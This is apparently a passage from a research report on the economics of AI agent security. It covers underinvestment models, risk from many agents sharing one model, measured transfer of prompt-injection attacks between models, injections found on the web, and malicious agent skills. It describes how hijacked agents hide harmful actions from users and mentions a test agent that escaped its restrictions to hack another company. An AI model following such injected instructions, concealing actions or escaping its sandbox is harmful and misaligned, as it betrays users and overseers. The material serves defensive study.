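Tipping occurs when protection by some firms makes it worthwhile for all the others. It cannot occur at a cost of $240,000, because protection never saves a firm more than $200,000, even if every partner is safe. Suppose better tools cut the cost to $150,000. In the 50-firm network, a firm would then protect itself if no more than two partners were unprotected. Somebody would have to persuade 47 firms to protect themselves before the last three did so on their own.

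Tipping is easier when firms are unequal. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to firms with different costs and risks, and found that a single firm or a small group can sometimes change everyone else's best choice. Imagine ten small firms that all depend on one large supplier. Each small firm has the same 20% risk and $1,000,000 loss as before, and would pay $150,000 for protection. Each has a 1% chance of infecting any other, but the supplier, if unprotected, has a 30% chance of infecting each of them. While nobody protects, protection would save a small firm about $128,000, so it declines. Once the supplier protects, the saving rises to about $183,000, and all ten small firms protect too.

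If protection costs the supplier $500,000 more than it saves, the supplier won't go first, even though the small firms would together gain about $3.4 million if it did. The small firms could pay the supplier the $500,000 and still benefit, if they could agree on who pays.

A firm that cannot persuade all the others on its own may still persuade a second, and the two together may persuade a third. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading. In a later paper, also titled *Interdependent Security*, they show that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to win over. For agents, a marketplace, a large model developer or a company that holds tokens for hundreds of customers is a likelier starting point than many small deployers.

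Customers can apply pressure too. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines with baggage screening could refuse transfers from those without it. Cloudflare similarly made outside services meet stricter controls before reconnecting after the Drift theft. A large customer has this leverage, but a supplier could do without a small customer's business.

### Harm to people outside the game

In the two-firm game, the firms harm each other, so an agreement between them could solve the problem. It would not help the client in the travel example, whose losses appear in neither firm's accounts. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) accounts for such outsiders with a factor e, the amount they lose for each dollar the firm loses. If a breach has probability p and costs the firm L, the firm's expected loss is pL and society's is (1 + e)pL. For the flight-search extension, where others stood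 to lose 19 times as much as its author, e is 19.

The firm in Choi's model chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it, and the factor e distorts both choices. In Choi's illustration based on financial services, e is 1, meaning outsiders lose as much as the firm. On the model's scale, the firm deploys 1.84 units and spends 0.58 defending each. By Choi's formulas, a planner who counted everyone's losses would deploy 0.53 units and spend 1.24 defending each. A regulator that could limit deployment but not improve the firm's defences would cut deployment further, to 0.26, because each unit would remain poorly defended.

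A firm can look cautious and still expose others to too much risk of loss. Choi finds that when breaches are very costly, a firm can respond to a more capable system by deploying less AI, because it gives such a system wider access and so has more to lose. Even then, it may deploy more than is best for society.

These results depend on several simplifications. Choi models one firm rather than many, keeps e the same however widely the firm deploys, and assumes that more capable AI comes with broader access to the firm's systems. Choi acknowledges that careful access controls can prevent this broader access. The values of e, from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, are illustrations, not estimates. The model also includes the harm deployment does to outsiders but none of the benefits, such as faster service for the firm's customers. If those benefits are large, firms may deploy too little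 AI even while spending too little on defending it.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that supply agents. When an agent works inside a user's account on another company's site, a failure partly harms the site and its other users, so the supplier gains only part of the value of making the agent safer. In their model, suppliers also have less reason to invest if the site can block agents whenever it likes, because a supplier may spend heavily on making its agent safe for that site and then lose access. In the travel example, the airline's freedom to exclude all agents would weaken the developer's reason to build one that the airline could trust.

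### When protection sends the attacker elsewhere

In the cases so far, one firm's protection has never harmed another, but it can when attackers choose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal use the example of a burglar choosing among identical houses. A visible alarm on one house sends the burglar to another, so it protects the owner but raises the neighbours' risk. This side effect is a targeting externality.

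If an attacker will steal $1,000,000 from one of ten equally likely targets, each firm expects to lose $100,000. If one firm buys a visible defence that always works, its expected loss falls to zero, and that of each of the other nine rises to about $111,000. The total expected loss is still $1,000,000, so the firm's spending has only shifted its share to the others.

If the defence cost $150,000, no firm would buy it first. But if an insurer or a large customer required four firms to have it, the remaining six would each expect to lose about $167,000, so they would buy it too. All ten would then have spent $1,500,000 to prevent a theft of $1,000,000. Tipping can therefore leave a group worse off if the protection only diverts attacks. The spending is even more wasteful if the attacker moves on to an eleventh firm.

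Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a concealed device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it makes stealing any car riskier. Owners who installed it received less than 10% of the total benefit to society, and too few bought it. Whether a firm spends too much or too little on agent security therefore depends partly on whether attackers can see the protection, and on whether it catches them or only turns them away.

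*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies this reasoning to cybersecurity in which both sides use AI. Its formal model has one attacker and one defender, who protects several systems, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops. If the defender must divide a fixed capacity for analysing warnings among ten systems and treats each separately, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one system. If what the defender learns on each system fully informs detection on all the others, the number of systems makes no difference. If it informs detection on the others half as strongly, the attacker's advantage is about 1.8 times what it would be with one system.

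Bono then extends the argument to many defenders. A firm can connect warnings from its own systems, but it cannot detect a campaign that becomes visible only when warnings from several firms are combined. Google and Cloudflare, for example, both logged the same tool during the Drift theft. A firm that shares such a sighting helps everyone but receives only a small part of the benefit, so firms share too little. Each firm also spends money to make itself a less attractive target than its neighbours. As a result, firms spend too much on diverting attackers and too little on shared detection, which they would have to fund jointly.

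Bono calls this double failure a conjecture because the formal model does not include several defenders competing to avoid attack. The model also assumes that the attacker always goes after the target with the highest expected value. Shared detection cannot prevent the initial compromise of a supplier, but it can help firms notice what the attacker does next. In the Drift case, that next stage lasted ten days, and an early warning might have helped the firms that the attackers reached last.

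These findings are compatible with the earlier models because the two describe different attacks. Protection against a breach that spreads also makes a firm's partners safer, so firms buy too little of it. A defence that diverts attackers to other firms can make those firms less safe, and firms may buy too much of it. For example, a deployer that limits what its agent can reach reduces the damage a breach can pass on, but one that only makes its login page harder to attack than a competitor's may shift the damage to the competitor.

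### Many agents on one model

Firms can also fail together without infecting one another if they all rely on the same model. Imagine 100 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a failure costing $1,000,000. If the failures are independent, the firms together lose $1,000,000 in an average year, and the chance of ten or more failing in one year is less than one in a million. If all 100 depend on one model that has a 1% chance of failing each year, their average loss is the same, but it comes as $100,000,000 in a single year, about once a century.

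A firm choosing between a popular model and a less common one may see no difference in security, since its own risk is 1% either way. It has good reasons to choose the popular one, which is often better or cheaper and works with more extensions. But when many firms fail in the same week, investigators are busy, insurers face all the claims at once, and customers have nowhere else to go. Each firm that joins the majority makes these problems slightly worse, and almost all of the added harm falls on others.

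Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, study this problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Banks normally reduce risk by lending to many borrowers whose misfortunes are unrelated. Nagaraj and Lee show that spreading work over more agents doesn't reduce the risk from a fault in the AI model those agents share, so the average loss in the worst cases stays above a minimum however many agents there are. In their mathematical model, firms that can infect one another also underinvest in prevention, by an amount proportional to the harm each can do to its neighbours.

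Concentration is more dangerous when attacks are deliberate, because an attacker's gain from compromising a shared model grows with the number of firms that use it, while the cost of the attack may hardly change. Once enough firms use the model, it becomes the most profitable target.

There is also a good case for concentration. A widely used model is probably the best-defended part of the ecosystem, and its developer can correct a flaw for every customer at once. With a hundred separate models, a hundred developers would have to find and fix their own flaws, and some would be slow or incompetent. If concentration cut the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, the average yearly loss in the example would fall from $1,000,000 to $200,000. A failure would still cost $100,000,000, but it would happen only once every 500 years on average.

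Nagaraj and Lee accept that strong defences and the fear of retaliation deter most attackers from a shared model. But they argue that the worst cases come from attackers who care little about effort or retaliation, such as a state preparing to cause disruption, so a history of mostly criminal attacks on easier targets is weak evidence about the danger. Their warning is reasonable, though it makes the size of the danger hard to test, because years without a disaster would fit both a serious threat and a negligible one.

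Central control let Salesforce and Salesloft cancel the Drift tokens on a single day after the theft, which hundreds of separate suppliers could hardly have done. Even that was too late for Cloudflare, because a central fix can limit harm still in progress but cannot recall stolen information. Nagaraj and Lee make the same distinction and conclude that only measures taken beforehand reduce the risk of large-scale irreversible harm. The channel a developer uses to send out fixes is also a shared dependency, since a faulty update reaches everyone as quickly as a fix does.

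Using several models helps only to the extent that an attack on one fails against the others, which has to be measured. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents running on different models can still fail together if they copy one another's decisions under stress. A deployer that adds a second model also takes on another supplier and another set of credentials to protect. The case for diversity is therefore strongest for irreversible actions, such as large payments, where a second model from another developer could check the first.

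### Size, reputation and missing data

Some firms have better incentives than these models suggest. A company that owned both firms in the two-firm game would compare $480,000 with $560,000 and protect both. A large provider is partly in that position, because when it runs the model, the agent and the payment feature, a failure in one damages its business in the others. It can make a good decision without bearing all the harm. The extension author bore one-twentieth of the losses, but a company that bore a quarter would have had enough reason to buy the $20,000 security review.

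Size is only a partial remedy. A company that bears a quarter of the harm will still reject any measure that costs more than a quarter of the harm it prevents. A large company's divisions may also ignore the risks they create for one another. Kunreuther and Heal point to Barings, a British bank that collapsed because of a single trader in its Singapore office.

Reputation can have a similar effect. If a breach in the two-firm game also drove away customers worth $400,000, the total loss would rise to $1,400,000. Protecting would then save a firm $252,000 even if its partner did nothing, so both firms would pay the $240,000 for protection. In the 50-firm network, though, the lost customers would raise the return to protecting alone only from $1,150 to about $1,600. Legal liability for harm passed on to a partner could also change a firm's decision in the two-firm game.

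Reputational pressure also works only if customers know whom to blame. Salesloft had a recognized name and business customers who could leave, but the ClawHub uploaders had neither. And a tenant whose details leaked through Drift could not punish Salesloft by taking business elsewhere. These pressures therefore work best on well-known companies with paying customers and worst on small extension authors and anonymous publishers, which matters because the least disciplined parties set the level of safety in a weakest-link system.

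None of these models uses measured data on how agents fail. Kunreuther and Heal wrote about airlines and older computer networks. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and treat calibration as an unsolved problem. Choi scales losses by industry using IBM's figures on the cost of data breaches, but notes that no dataset records how the access firms grant their AI systems varies with the systems' capability. The models can show that sensible choices may add up to a bad result, and under what conditions, but not how large the shortfall in protection is.

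Survey evidence fits the theory but does not confirm it. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Firms that expect others to bear the losses would behave this way, but so would firms that do not understand the risk or lack the staff to manage it. Comparing agents within the same firm could help separate these explanations. A firm that carefully restricts agents able to spend its own money, but not those that handle only customers' data, understands the risk well enough and is responding to who bears the losses.

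## How do attack methods spread between agents and between attackers?

An attack transfers when it is developed against one model or agent and also works against another. How much a firm gains from using two different models depends on how often this happens. Methods also spread between people, as attackers publish, sell, copy or adapt them. Researchers have measured transfer in some detail using competitions and benchmarks, but they know less about how methods spread between attackers, partly because two people who use the same trick may have thought of it independently.

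### A contest to hijack agents

Some of the best data come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. Several AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped design it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

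Each of the 41 tasks gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages or reviewing a code change. The participant wrote one piece of the content the agent would read. In most tasks, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In the inbox task, for example, the agent had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Concealment matters because few users read the full log of an agent's steps, so a victim who sees a normal reply has no reason to report anything.

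The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 tasks in the main rounds and against Claude Opus 4.5 on 13. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate on every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 score similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

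Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, so the rates do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. This bound is rough, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. Under the same conditions, an attacker as skilled as those few would beat the average.

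At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts for each success, compared with about 12 at 8.5%. Reusing a successful attack is much easier than finding one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

A family of 63 attacks, which shared a fictional setting and differed by only a few words, worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine of the models. This shows that a single idea can work across many tasks and different developers' models. It doesn't show that participants copied one another, because one person wrote all 63 attacks.

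### From strong models to weak ones

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 44 of these had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but those 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Qwen3 VL attacks worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

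This pattern may be exaggerated, because participants could try an attack on one model and, if it worked, adapt it for another. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the transfer rates. An attack that reached Claude Opus 4.5 may already have worked on several weaker models, which would be part of the reason the participant kept using it.

A second experiment avoids this problem because nobody chose which attacks to carry over. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted attacks in existing copies of six popular websites and ran the same 630 combinations of task and attack on each of six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-5 (13%) and most often against DeepSeek-R1 (43%). Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also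 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Part of that gap arises because attacks succeed more often against some models than others. If 43% of the attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 and only 13% worked on GPT-5, then at most 30% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also work on GPT-5, even if every attack that worked on GPT-5 were among them. By the same reasoning, the average transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to the other five models could not have exceeded about 50%, so 39.1% is fairly close to the maximum.

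Claude Sonnet 3.7 was vulnerable to 20% of all the attacks, but to 90% of those that had worked on GPT-5. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the second figure would also be about 20%. The result agrees with the Arena's, although the six models are now old and a click is only the first step of most real attacks.

The strength of a second model therefore matters to a deployer, as well as its independence. Suppose an agent runs on Qwen3 VL and a second model checks its large payments. If the checker is Claude Opus 4.5, an attack that deceives the agent will rarely deceive the checker. If the roles are reversed, roughly half or more of the attacks that deceive the agent might also deceive the checker. Neither experiment tested models in pairs, though, and an attacker who knew about the checker could try to write an attack that worked on both. The deployer could make this harder by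 showing the checker only the proposed payment, not the text the agent had read.

### An attacking model that works on unfamiliar targets

In both experiments, people wrote the attacks or assembled them from templates. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to write attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as its final target. They then tested it on six models not used in its training, using 560 simulated cases in shopping, software development and daily life.

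| Target model | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before its training, the same small model never exceeded a 0.2% success rate against any of the six target models, even with ten attempts at each case. A standard attack supplied with the benchmark failed completely against five of them and worked 3.6% of the time against the Qwen model, a version that its developers had specially trained to resist prompt injection.

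The attacks that transferred in the Arena were fixed pieces of text, but this attacking model has a transferable skill. It writes a new attack for each case, so a filter that recognises known attacks would be less useful against it. The skill also carried over to an updated product. Yin and colleagues trained their model further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and then tried it on Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had presented as more resistant. With ten attempts, it succeeded in 73.9% of cases on the new version, compared with 82.3% on the old one.

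All of this took place in simulations that exposed no real users. Three of the six targets were "flash" models, a label developers usually give to their lighter and cheaper versions, so the results may overstate the danger to the strongest models. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an attacker to train their own models to resist attacks.

### Why the same attack works on different models

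None of the models can reliably tell instructions from data, and all have learned in training to follow the instructions they read. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training probably exploits this shared tendency, while an attack on a poorly defended model may need only a simple trick that better models ignore. This would explain why attacks transfer mainly from well-defended models to poorly defended ones. They inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and have not tested it directly.

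Some of the knowledge that transfers is about the agent's surroundings. Korgul and colleagues found that planted buttons worked more than three times as often as links, and that mentioning the user's actual task raised attack success by up to nearly six times. An attacker who learns where to place an instruction on a shopping site can use that knowledge against any agent that shops there, whichever model it runs on.

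Differences between agents also limit transfer. In the Arena, only one tactic ranked among the three most successful against all three types of agent: those that used tools, those that wrote code and those that operated a screen. The tactic with the highest success rate overall, which imitates a model's own reasoning, dropped out of the top three when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks across models. They suspect this happened because models format their reasoning differently.

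Good training can block attacks that work on almost all other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or xAI's Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, where the rate was between 1% and 5%. Of all the collected attacks, 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro, because participants had tailored some of the attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro but none to Gemini 3 Pro.

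### What a known method costs the next attacker

Finding an attack costs much more than repeating it, so the cost of discovery can be spread across many victims and attackers. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $5, an invented figure. At the Arena's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, finding an attack that works takes about 200 attempts, or $1,000. If the attack then works half the time, each further victim costs about $10. An attacker who can steal $50 from each victim needs 25 victims to recover the initial $1,000. A second attacker who gets the method for free profits from the first victim.

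Once someone has paid $1,000 to discover an attack, other attackers can find it worthwhile to use it on people who weren't worth a $1,000 effort. If the agent used to develop the attack had been ten times harder to beat, the discovery would have cost $10,000. That would have made users of every agent the attack transfers to safer, though none of them would have paid the agent's developer for the added security.

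An attack method endangers more people when it transfers to more models. A method found on a weak model mostly endangers users of other weak models. It takes more work to find a method that beats the strongest model, but such a method endangers nearly everyone.

The example assumes conditions that favor the attacker. In the Arena, a repeat attempt faced exactly the same conversation as the original, whereas a real attacker's next victim will have a different inbox and different tools. If the first victim notices and reports the attack, developers can also train their models on it or block it, so the method may no longer work for the second attacker. Whether the first loss makes the next attack easier or harder depends on who learns of the method first, and concealing the attack gives attackers more time to reuse it.

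### What is already on the web

Contests show what skilled people can do when paid to try. To find out what people are doing outside contests, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software looked for known phrases, Google's Gemini model sorted the results, and people checked those that remained.

Most of the initial results were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI tools away from a site, and marketing text with instructions for AI assistants to favour a business. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some of these contained instructions for AI tools to send login details to an email address. Google judged most of them to be crude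 experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Three months is too short to establish a trend, though at that pace the number would triple in a year. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

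Khodayari and colleagues classified only 13 of these injections as attempts to extract secrets. They classified 8,894 as disruptive, mostly for instructing AI tools to produce gibberish. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors. Some injections had more than one purpose. Site operators had placed about 80% of the web archive's injections on their own pages. Many of the people spreading these methods are therefore website owners, not criminals, and much of the activity looks like a dispute between them and the companies that collect their content.

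Most of the injections also failed. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did worst, at 8% when they received the page as plain text, while closed models followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials. The test was limited because a model that is only summarising a page can't send an email or make a payment. An agent with those powers could do real damage even if it rarely followed injected instructions.

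Both searches could find only the kinds of attack they were designed to detect. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they could easily have missed attacks that were disguised or written in another language. A site can also show an injection only to particular agents. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including private email, where the inbox attack in the Arena would take place.

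### Copying, a common source or coincidence

When the same method turns up in several places, one attacker may have used it repeatedly, one may have copied another, several may have learned it from the same publication, or each may have invented it independently. The economic argument depends on which explanation is true. If the second attacker would have found the method anyway, the first discovery did not make the second attack easier, and keeping the method secret would not have protected anyone.

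To prove that an attack was copied, an investigator needs a trace that independent work would not leave, such as an unusual mistake, another author's name or a record of a sale. Similar wording alone is weaker evidence. In the Arena, nine participants produced a group of 19 similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues say participants may have arrived at similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques.

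The injections on the web look like a clearer case of copying. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 basic wordings, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the total. But four of the ten most common wordings each appeared on only one site, where a single operator or the users of a single platform could have produced every copy. Two others appeared on 373 and 1,018 sites, although one hosting company or piece of software might have placed the same text on hundreds of them. The researchers' search phrases also favoured familiar wordings, so attacks on the web may be more varied than these figures suggest.

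Among malicious extensions, a few attackers reusing a method can easily look like many attackers copying it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 607 (86%) used the same delivery method as the main ClawHub campaign, falsely claiming that the skill needs an extra program. However, two accounts had uploaded 569 of the skills. Even if all 569 used this method, at least 38 skills from other accounts used it too. Imitators may have made some of those, and the same people may have uploaded others under different names.

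Guo and colleagues also found a closer match, between a skill that posed as a calculator and an older malicious Python package. Both contained code for taking remote control of a computer, and the code did exactly the same thing in each, with only the attacker's address changed. This is better evidence of a link than a shared trick would be, but it does not show that one author copied the other. Short routines of this kind circulate widely, and both authors may have taken theirs from a third source. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving established methods from software packages and phishing emails into skills.

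Only 12 of the 703 skills did something with no equivalent in older malware, such as rewriting an agent's goals. One of these told the agent to collect other agents' instructions and pass the skill's message on to those agents. Guo and colleagues do not report that any agent did so.

Honest developers can also spread a flaw by reusing skills. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found 1.06 million pairs that were copies or closely related. Two-thirds of the skills appeared in at least one pair, and 95.3% of the pairs linked skills by different authors. The share of skills is a better measure of how common reuse is than the number of pairs, because a single family of 1,000 similar skills produces almost 500,000 pairs.

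Some of this copying is certain. In one case, a developer reorganised another person's skill and moved all its code into separate files, but left the original author's name in the description. In most cases, however, similarity cannot show who copied whom, or whether both authors started from the same original.

Marketplaces could use such links to trace a problem. Zhu and colleagues started with 938 skills containing code that security tools look for and followed the links to 6,376 related skills, 2,676 of which contained the same kind of code. Such code is often legitimate, so these are not counts of dangerous skills. But if one of the original skills proved to be flawed, it would make sense to check the skills linked to it next, and a scanner that examines each skill separately would miss the connection.

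### Tools and cheap models

Tools let people use attack methods they do not understand. The attackers in the ClawHub campaign used malware that anyone could rent by the month. Google's scan found a possible example involving prompt injection, elaborate marketing text that appeared to come from an automated product for improving a site's search ranking. If it did, the site's owner may not have needed to know anything about prompt injection.

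The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described the same process in ordinary hacking. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to break into computer systems. Developers originally built these frameworks so that organisations could test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had observed a rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, along with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. Among the frameworks, Artex was receiving the most attention, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

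This evidence concerns attacks carried out with agents and is of little use for estimating how often agents themselves are attacked. It shows that a method can become cheaper without becoming more advanced. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were also easy to detect, at least for now, and the agency said standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

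Official descriptions of the rise differ because it is so recent. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that software companies were finding and fixing flaws much faster with AI, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. The two statements may cover different kinds of attack, since an attacker can use AI to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection without exploiting any newly discovered flaw. Neither article gives a count of attacks.

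### From publication to use

None of these studies measures how long a published method takes to reach criminals. Google's scan, which comes closest, found no significant number of the data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025, and Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research "at scale". The last scan covered February 2026, between two and fourteen months after publication, depending on the attack.

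That is a long time for a method that anyone can read about. Attackers may not have known about the research, or they may have found it still easier to steal passwords by older means. Google suggests that agents had not been reliable enough to be worth attacking, and expects this to change as agents improve. Attackers may also have already been using the methods in private email, which neither search covered.

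Many of the injections common on the web are too old to be a response to research published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year before, 66% already contained an injection.

Researchers could use the same archives to measure the delay. For each method, they would need to know when it was published and when it first appeared on a web page, in a marketplace or in an incident report. They would also need to include methods that attackers used before anyone published them. Otherwise, publication would always seem to come first, and researchers might blame it for attacks that had already begun.

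## Why does one agent's failure lower trust in other agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing for hacking ability had escaped its restrictions, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The trade press quickly extended the concern to other agents. InternetRetailing's *OpenAI ‘rogue’ AI incident raises trust questions* (2026) treated the incident as a problem for shopping agents in general, although only one company's experimental system had misbehaved.

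Such a spillover can come from reasonable inference or from overgeneralising, and the same fall in trust can contain some of both.

### How much doubt is reasonable

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that agents as a class share a serious flaw. If they do, each provider has a 50% chance of an incident in any year. If they do not, the chance is 5%. The user therefore estimates a 9.5% chance that provider B will have an incident in a given year, which is the sum of 5% from the case with the flaw (10% of 50%) and 4.5% from the case without it (90% of 5%).

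Then provider A has an incident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the new probability of a shared flaw. Before the incident, 5 of the 9.5 percentage points came from the case with the flaw, so the probability of a shared flaw is now 5 divided by 9.5, or 53%. Although B did nothing, the estimate for B triples to about 29%, which is 53% of 50% plus 47% of 5%.

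If any flaw at A belongs to A alone, the user learns nothing about B, and the user's estimate for B should stay at 9.5%. If the user thinks the two providers are equally likely to be alike or unrelated in this respect, the estimate should rise to about 19%. How much A's failure should lower trust in B therefore depends on how similar the agents are. It also depends on which agent is stronger. Attacks that beat well-defended models usually beat weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weaker models seldom beat well-defended ones, so a strong agent's failure is a better reason to doubt a weak agent than the other way round.

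The estimate for B should also depend on what caused the incident at A. If A lost a password in a way that is equally likely with or without the shared flaw, the estimate should return to 9.5%. The Drift theft, in which attackers took stored tokens, was a good reason to doubt other suppliers that hold tokens for many customers, but a poor reason to doubt an agent that holds none.

Users should also count the providers that had no incident, which rarely make the news.

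| What the user takes into account | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of an incident at B next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 9.5% |
| One incident, at A | 53% | 29% |
| One incident, and a quiet year at four other providers | 8% | 8.5% |
| One incident, and a quiet year at nine other providers | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| Two incidents, at different providers | 92% | 46% |
| Three incidents, at different providers | 99% | 50% |

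With these numbers, four providers without reported incidents should lower suspicion of B by more than the incident at A raises it. A user who hears only about A will be too suspicious of B, even if they reason perfectly about A. But the table assumes that users would hear of every incident. Attackers often hide their attacks, so a year without reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

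### Treating algorithms as all alike

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the main evidence for overgeneralisation, from 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a failure in a public service, such as a wrong calculation of disability benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of mistake elsewhere, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

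| Failure described | Participants | Rating for another algorithm | Rating for another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of fraud | 202 with technical backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate given | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

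The gap was between about half a point and one point in the main studies, or 0.32 to 0.65 when divided by the spread of the answers, which researchers usually call small to medium. In the study of 502 participants, scores on a 16-question test of technical knowledge about AI made no difference to the gap.

The perceived similarity of the algorithms did matter. In a further study with 403 people, the algorithm's rating was 5.28 and the person's 4.39. When participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. People who learned that the algorithms differed stopped treating one as evidence about another, which is the correct reasoning in the Bayesian example. People seem to err more in assuming that algorithms are similar than in reasoning from that assumption.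 The assumption is probably wrong for benefit systems built by separate contractors, but it is closer to the truth for agents that run on the same few models.

The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. That result is harder to interpret, because participants may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Their results don't show how far the news lowered anyone's trust, because the study had no group that read about no failure. The news may still have put some people off applying for benefits. On a seven-point scale, parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes were about one point less willing to apply for family benefits calculated by an algorithm than parents who had read about a person's mistakes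 were to apply for benefits calculated by a person.

All of these failures were ordinary errors, with no attacker involved.

### Judging every AI by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments that used a scenario closer to security. An office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In a comparison version, the assistant installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants rated, again from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

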